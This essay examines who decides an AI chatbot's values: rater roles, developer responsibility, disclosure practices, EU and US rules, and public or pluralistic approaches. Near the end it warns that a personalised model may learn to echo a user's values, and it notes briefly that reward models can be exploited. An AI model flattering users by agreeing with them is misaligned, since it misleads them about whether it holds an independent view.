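Under extension, 55 raters got the answer wrong, and the developer can correct or replace them. Under evidence, 55% is a poor estimate because the sample contains too few drivers. The sentence offended 85% of the drivers and 35% of the others, and drivers make up about 70% of the city, so the citywide figure is about 70% (0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 35%). Under authority, these 100 raters have no standing because they do not represent the city, and the developer needs a new panel. Even if 70 of the new panel's 100 members find the sentence offensive, 25 of those 70 may think a chatbot should still be able to write it, and the panel would then allow it by 55 votes to 45.

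The raters' role also affects who is responsible for a mistake. Under extension, Coyne holds the developer responsible even when a rater misreads company policy, because the developer wrote the policy and can overrule any label. When raters supply evidence, they are responsible for reporting honestly, and the developer is responsible for asking the right people the right question. Members of a panel with real authority share responsibility for a bad decision, as voters do, although the developer still chose how to set up the panel.

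Raters can also give evidence about facts, such as whether a ban cut traffic by a fifth. A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 supports using a majority verdict for such questions. If each rater is independently right 60% of the time, the majority verdict of 11 raters is right about 75% of the time, and that of 101 raters about 98%. But if raters are right less than half the time, a larger group is more likely to be wrong. The theorem doesn't hold when raters share a source of error, such as a tendency to trust longer answers.

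Developers have used raters both to apply the developers' judgement and to contribute their own. OpenAI's researchers treated InstructGPT's raters mainly as an extension of themselves, but also asked candidates how well they could identify speech that was sensitive for different groups. That question makes more sense if raters know something the researchers don't. The Anthropic researchers who collected the hh-rlhf dataset let crowdworkers interpret helpfulness and harmlessness "as they see fit", but discussed hard cases with them in a chat channel.

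OpenAI instructed raters to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" but did not make clear by whose standard. Coyne suggests that such vagueness may partly explain why raters often disagree. A developer could test this by giving two groups of raters the same answers with differently worded instructions.

He is more worried about what he calls "responsibility laundering". A company might say that experts or representatives of the public made a judgement, while removing raters who disagreed with its staff. It would then appear to have handed over responsibility that it had in fact kept.

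### A different role for each kind of question

Coyne recommends collecting separate ratings for separate qualities. The designers would decide matters of style according to their own taste, because a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks to people. Raters with relevant knowledge would judge accuracy, and a sample of the community would judge what is offensive. A representative panel would decide how the model handles political controversies.

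His example of a political question is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. He accepts that the question has a factual answer, but would still let a panel of representatives of the public decide, because a refusal raises questions of democratic legitimacy. The panel could then vote for the chatbot to withhold a well-established fact because many people dispute it. It would be safer for panels to decide only how models handle contested values, and for models to answer factual questions based on the evidence.

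The developer must also combine the separate ratings. Suppose a blunt answer scores 2 for accuracy and −1 for politeness, while a vaguer answer scores 1 for each. With equal weights, the vaguer answer wins by 2 to 1. If accuracy counts three times as much, the blunt answer wins by 5 to 4. Coyne points out that every reward contains such weights, even if nobody states them, and that the same three roles could be used to decide who chooses the weights. But someone must first choose the role, so the question of who decides remains.

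A panel's authority may also weaken during training. Its members can vote on a few thousand answers, but the reward model trained on those votes scores millions that no member has seen. Those scores may conflict with some of the votes and reflect leanings from the base model. To control the result, a panel would have to inspect the finished chatbot as well as the comparisons used to train it. It is also unclear whom a panel can speak for, because a representative sample of Americans has no obvious authority over a user in Kenya.

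Much of Coyne's proposal is still sound despite these objections. A developer can ask whether an answer is true separately from whether it is offensive, and Coyne cites research in which ratings of separate aspects worked better than overall ones. The developer can also tell raters and the public whose standard applies, which takes almost no effort.

### Responsibility from rater to user

Suppose a local newspaper adds a chatbot to its website, and the chatbot tells a reader that opposing a car ban is selfish. People usually hold someone responsible for a result to the extent that they could control and foresee it. A rater who followed instructions and compared one pair of answers had little ability to control or foresee what the chatbot would say. A contractor that trained its raters badly or paid them to rush had more influence.

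The newspaper chose the model and wrote its background instructions, and it could have tested the chatbot on local disputes before launch. If it told the chatbot to campaign for the ban, the opinion is mostly the newspaper's. If the reader asked for the harshest possible case against drivers, the reader is responsible for how they use the answer.

But a business can only answer for what it can find out. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees US federal agencies for the president, makes this point to government buyers in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies often get models through resellers, and what a reseller can tell them depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate.

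The case for holding the developer chiefly responsible is that it makes most of the decisions and is the only party that can see all of them. It picks the base model, the raters or judging models, the guidelines, the rule for combining verdicts, and the strength of training. The hundreds of raters who share the work are less responsible than the developer, because none of them chose the system. Coyne argues that developers have something like a property right to shape their models' style, as well as a reputation to protect. If so, it is reasonable to hold them answerable for the results of using that right.

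Developers can reply that they did not choose many of their models' values. A reward model can inherit leanings from its base model, and a student model can pick them up from its teacher. Gab wanted a conservative chatbot, so it would be odd to say the company endorsed the left-leaning arguments its chatbot often gave.

This reply reduces a developer's blame more than its duty to respond. A developer that could not have known about a lean did nothing wrong by releasing the model, but it is still better placed than anyone else to investigate a complaint, explain the cause and retrain the model. The excuse also weakens as research accumulates. A developer that copies another model's answers in 2026 can read about how opinions spread this way and test for it before release. If it finds a lean and releases the model anyway, it has chosen to accept that lean.

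Responsibility shifts again when a developer releases a model's weights. Anyone can then fine-tune the model, and the developer may never learn of it. The developer should still answer for the opinions of the version it released, but a company that trains a partisan chatbot from that version is responsible for the change.

### What developers publish and withhold

The public can see more of what developers want from their models than of how they train them. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of whether they disclose enough about their most important model. Three of the index's categories are especially relevant here:

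| Company | Policy on model behaviour (4 indicators) | How it acquired data (12 indicators) | Properties of the data (5 indicators) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Anthropic | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Google | 75% | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | 75% | 33% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 8% | 0% |
| xAI | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 67% | 31% | 15% |

Two of the 12 indicators on acquiring data concern the people who produce it. One covers the instructions the developer gives them, and the other covers their pay, location and legal protections. xAI scored zero in the category, so it met neither, and OpenAI met at most one. None of the 100 indicators specifically covers reward models, the age or politics of raters, or how the developer combines conflicting ratings. A company could therefore get a perfect score and still leave out much of what an outsider would need to trace a model's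 opinion to its source.

The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the two averages are not directly comparable because the 2025 edition changed the indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. Wan and colleagues interpret the drop as a decline in transparency, and some companies did stop publishing information they had disclosed before.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long rulebooks, and Anthropic and xAI have put system prompts online. Developers mostly keep rater guidelines and reward models private. Of the accounts of commercial developers' raters described above, the most detailed is still the one OpenAI published in 2022. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) cites OpenAI's account of GPT-5 as an example of how little newer documents reveal. That account mentions data that "our users or human trainers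 and researchers provide or generate", but doesn't say who the trainers are or what they were told.

Companies have several reasons for secrecy. Wan and colleagues mention competition between developers and copyright lawsuits, which make it risky to describe training data. Disclosing a model's risks can also help people who want to sue. Some companies that declined to take part in the index gave more practical reasons, and one said its team was too busy.

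Copyright concerns explain why companies don't disclose which books and news articles they train on, but not why they withhold rater guidelines, which they or their contractors wrote. Competition is a better argument for keeping preference data private, because good comparisons are expensive and a rival could train on them. It is a weaker reason to withhold the average age of raters. IBM's near-perfect total of 95 shows that extensive disclosure is possible, though IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may value disclosure more than consumers do.

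Developers could publish the most useful information without giving away their data. They could disclose their guidelines on contested subjects with a dated record of changes, the broad make-up of the rater workforce, the method for combining ratings, and the names of any models that wrote or judged the training answers. Reward models are harder to release safely, because people could use one to search for text that exploits its mistakes. Developers could instead let independent auditors submit test answers to the reward model and receive scores, which is all that most audits of open reward models required.

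### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to disclose some of this information, but mostly to regulators. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required providers of new general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The documentation must cover the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is designed to optimise, and how the provider obtained and selected its data. A regulator could reasonably ask for rater guidelines or details of a reward model under these headings, although the Act mentions neither.

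Under Article 53, providers only have to publish a summary of the content they used for training, so a resident who wants to know why a chatbot favours the car ban has no right to see the rater guidelines. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes a wider trend towards private disclosure in both voluntary commitments and new laws. Private disclosure can work if regulators have the staff and the will to use what they receive, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

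### The US government's neutrality rules

The US government has gone further and told its suppliers what their models' values should be. Trump's order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

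Rozenshtein (2025), in *Evaluating the "Woke AI" Executive Order*, thinks the word "intentionally" means the order's rule is aimed at fine-tuning and RLHF, not at values a model absorbs in pretraining. This reading spares developers blame for leanings they did not choose. It could also reward developers for not testing, because one that never checks for a political lean can more easily say it did not intend one.

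OMB told agencies in December 2025 how to apply the order. Agencies must at least ask suppliers for an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, user guidance, and a way to report answers that break the principles. For riskier uses, they can also request system prompts, details of training that affects accuracy, and the results of bias tests, such as those using paired political prompts. OMB advises against demanding model weights. A supplier that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

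Agencies have since applied the policy in different ways. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its own instructions in May. In October the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, adopted a contract clause that Will (2026) describes in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements, which companies had criticised. Suppliers must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models respond accurately and objectively. The government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time.

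The clause took effect on 19 October, with formal rulemaking still to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The next day, the Pentagon sent its buyers contract templates based on the original principles and told them that compliance was mandatory (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, 2026). The order therefore remains in force, but a supplier's obligations under it depend partly on which agency is buying.

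Many critics think the order replaces the developers' value judgements with the government's. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute, says it would make companies conform to the administration's ideology, and the digital rights group EFF calls it an attempt at censorship. The Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), called neutrality an "impossible, vague standard" that officials could use for their own purposes. The R Street Institute, a right-leaning group that favours free markets, also criticises the order, saying neutrality is a worthy aim but does not translate into rules the government can easily enforce.

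The order's opening supports the critics' case, because it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies. Like xAI's instruction to look for "woke ideology", it directs attention to one side's faults. OMB's version of the neutrality principle is more even-handed and leaves out the order's reference to DEI.

Rozenshtein defends the binding part of the order. He agrees that no model can have a "view from nowhere", but thinks a government can reasonably prefer one that does not volunteer firm positions on contested issues. The order covers only what the government buys, so on this view the government is choosing a tool for its own staff, much as the newspaper chose its chatbot. He also argues that a company could meet the neutrality principle by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or tests.

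That defence depends on fair enforcement, and the early signs are mixed. Hickok, whose organisation had complained to OMB about Grok, points out that agencies kept using the model after it produced conspiracy theories about South Africa and questioned the death toll of the Holocaust. She also notes that suppliers evaluate their own models and usually receive the user complaints about them. If officials punish one company's violations and overlook another's, they are enforcing their own preferences, even if the rule is worded neutrally.

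The order could also affect chatbots outside government if companies find it cheaper to train one model for everyone. Evidence of this is hard to interpret. Anthropic published Claude's scores for political even-handedness four months after the order, when the administration was accusing the company of liberal bias. But Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating*, notes that the company had been training Claude for even-handedness since early 2024.

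### Whose judgement should count

A developer that wants to choose its model's values responsibly could rely on its own judgement, ask the public, build models that reflect several viewpoints, or let each user choose.

One advantage of letting a model's designers choose its values is that everyone knows whom to blame. A small team can also write more coherent rules than a crowd, and can protect an unpopular minority when most people would not. But a few employees then set defaults for millions of people who did not choose those employees and cannot remove them. Customers have some power because they can switch to another chatbot, though less if the few leading companies make similar choices. People affected by someone else's use of a chatbot, such as a father whose relative asks one about a family quarrel, cannot switch.

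In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked the public what rules a chatbot should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how about 1,000 Americans, chosen to be broadly representative, submitted 1,127 proposals and cast more than 38,000 votes on them. They used Polis, an online platform that groups people who vote alike.

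The researchers looked for statements that both of the resulting groups supported. Polis measures this by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement, which favours statements supported across both groups over those with a large majority in only one. Suppose one group has 80% of the participants and the other 20%. If 90% of the large group and 30% of the small group support a statement, 78% of all participants support it, but its consensus score is 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27. A statement with 80% support in both groups scores 0.64.

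About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality, and on making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities. Its principles also tended to describe behaviour to encourage, while Anthropic's more often described behaviour to avoid. The researchers trained one model on each constitution. The two did equally well on language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on a test covering nine characteristics, including disability and physical appearance. The two models' answers on OpinionQA were politically similar.

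Proposals to put the common good before individual liberty, or the reverse, did not win support from both groups, so neither became a principle. Looking for consensus produces rules that most people can accept, but its weakness is that it leaves out the disputes where it matters most whose values the model follows. The model's answer to a question like the car ban still has to come from somewhere else.

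The public's role was also limited. The researchers removed some statements, merged similar ones and rewrote the rest as instructions for a judging model. Anthropic later added one of the resulting principles, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, but it was free to ignore the others. Coyne thinks collective constitutions probably combine authority with evidence. For Anthropic's commercial models, this constitution was closer to evidence, because the company kept the final decision.

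Pluralistic models are meant to preserve disagreement. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes models that present the range of reasonable views in one answer, models that adopt a particular view on request, and models that give different answers in proportion to how many people hold each view. Each user of the third kind might still see only one view.

Other methods change how training weighs different groups. Jury learning, which Coyne discusses, predicts how each rater would judge an answer and lets the developer choose the mix of people whose judgement counts. Another approach gives more weight to whichever group the model serves worst. Suppose residents make up 70% of a city's chatbot users and commuters 30%. Residents rate an answer in favour of the ban 0.9 out of 1 and commuters rate it 0.2, while both rate a balanced answer 0.65. The answer in favour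 has the higher average, 0.69, but the balanced answer ranks first under a rule that protects the worst-served group.

This protects minorities that ordinary averaging ignores, but the result depends heavily on which groups the developer counts. If people who believe that vaccines cause autism count as a group, the same rule could favour an answer that misleads everyone else. Someone must still decide which views are reasonable and which groups deserve protection, though pluralism was meant to share out value judgements of this kind.

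Personalisation avoids much of this conflict by giving people different models. PRISM's participants disagreed about which model was best, so many people might be happier with a model of their own. Personalising tone, length and level of detail seems harmless. But a model that learns what a user likes may also learn to agree with their values, and the user may then hear fewer reasons to change their mind.

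A user's choice of values for a chatbot can also harm other people. Someone who sets a chatbot to value loyalty above honesty may get the advice they want about covering up a colleague's mistake, while a customer bears the risk. Developers therefore need limits that apply to every user, and must choose them by one of the other methods.

Personalisation can make users more responsible for the answers they receive, but only if they know about it. A user who chooses a conservative or progressive adviser from a menu can expect its advice to lean that way. But when a chatbot infers users' politics from earlier conversations, they have not chosen its leaning and may mistake its agreement for an independent opinion.
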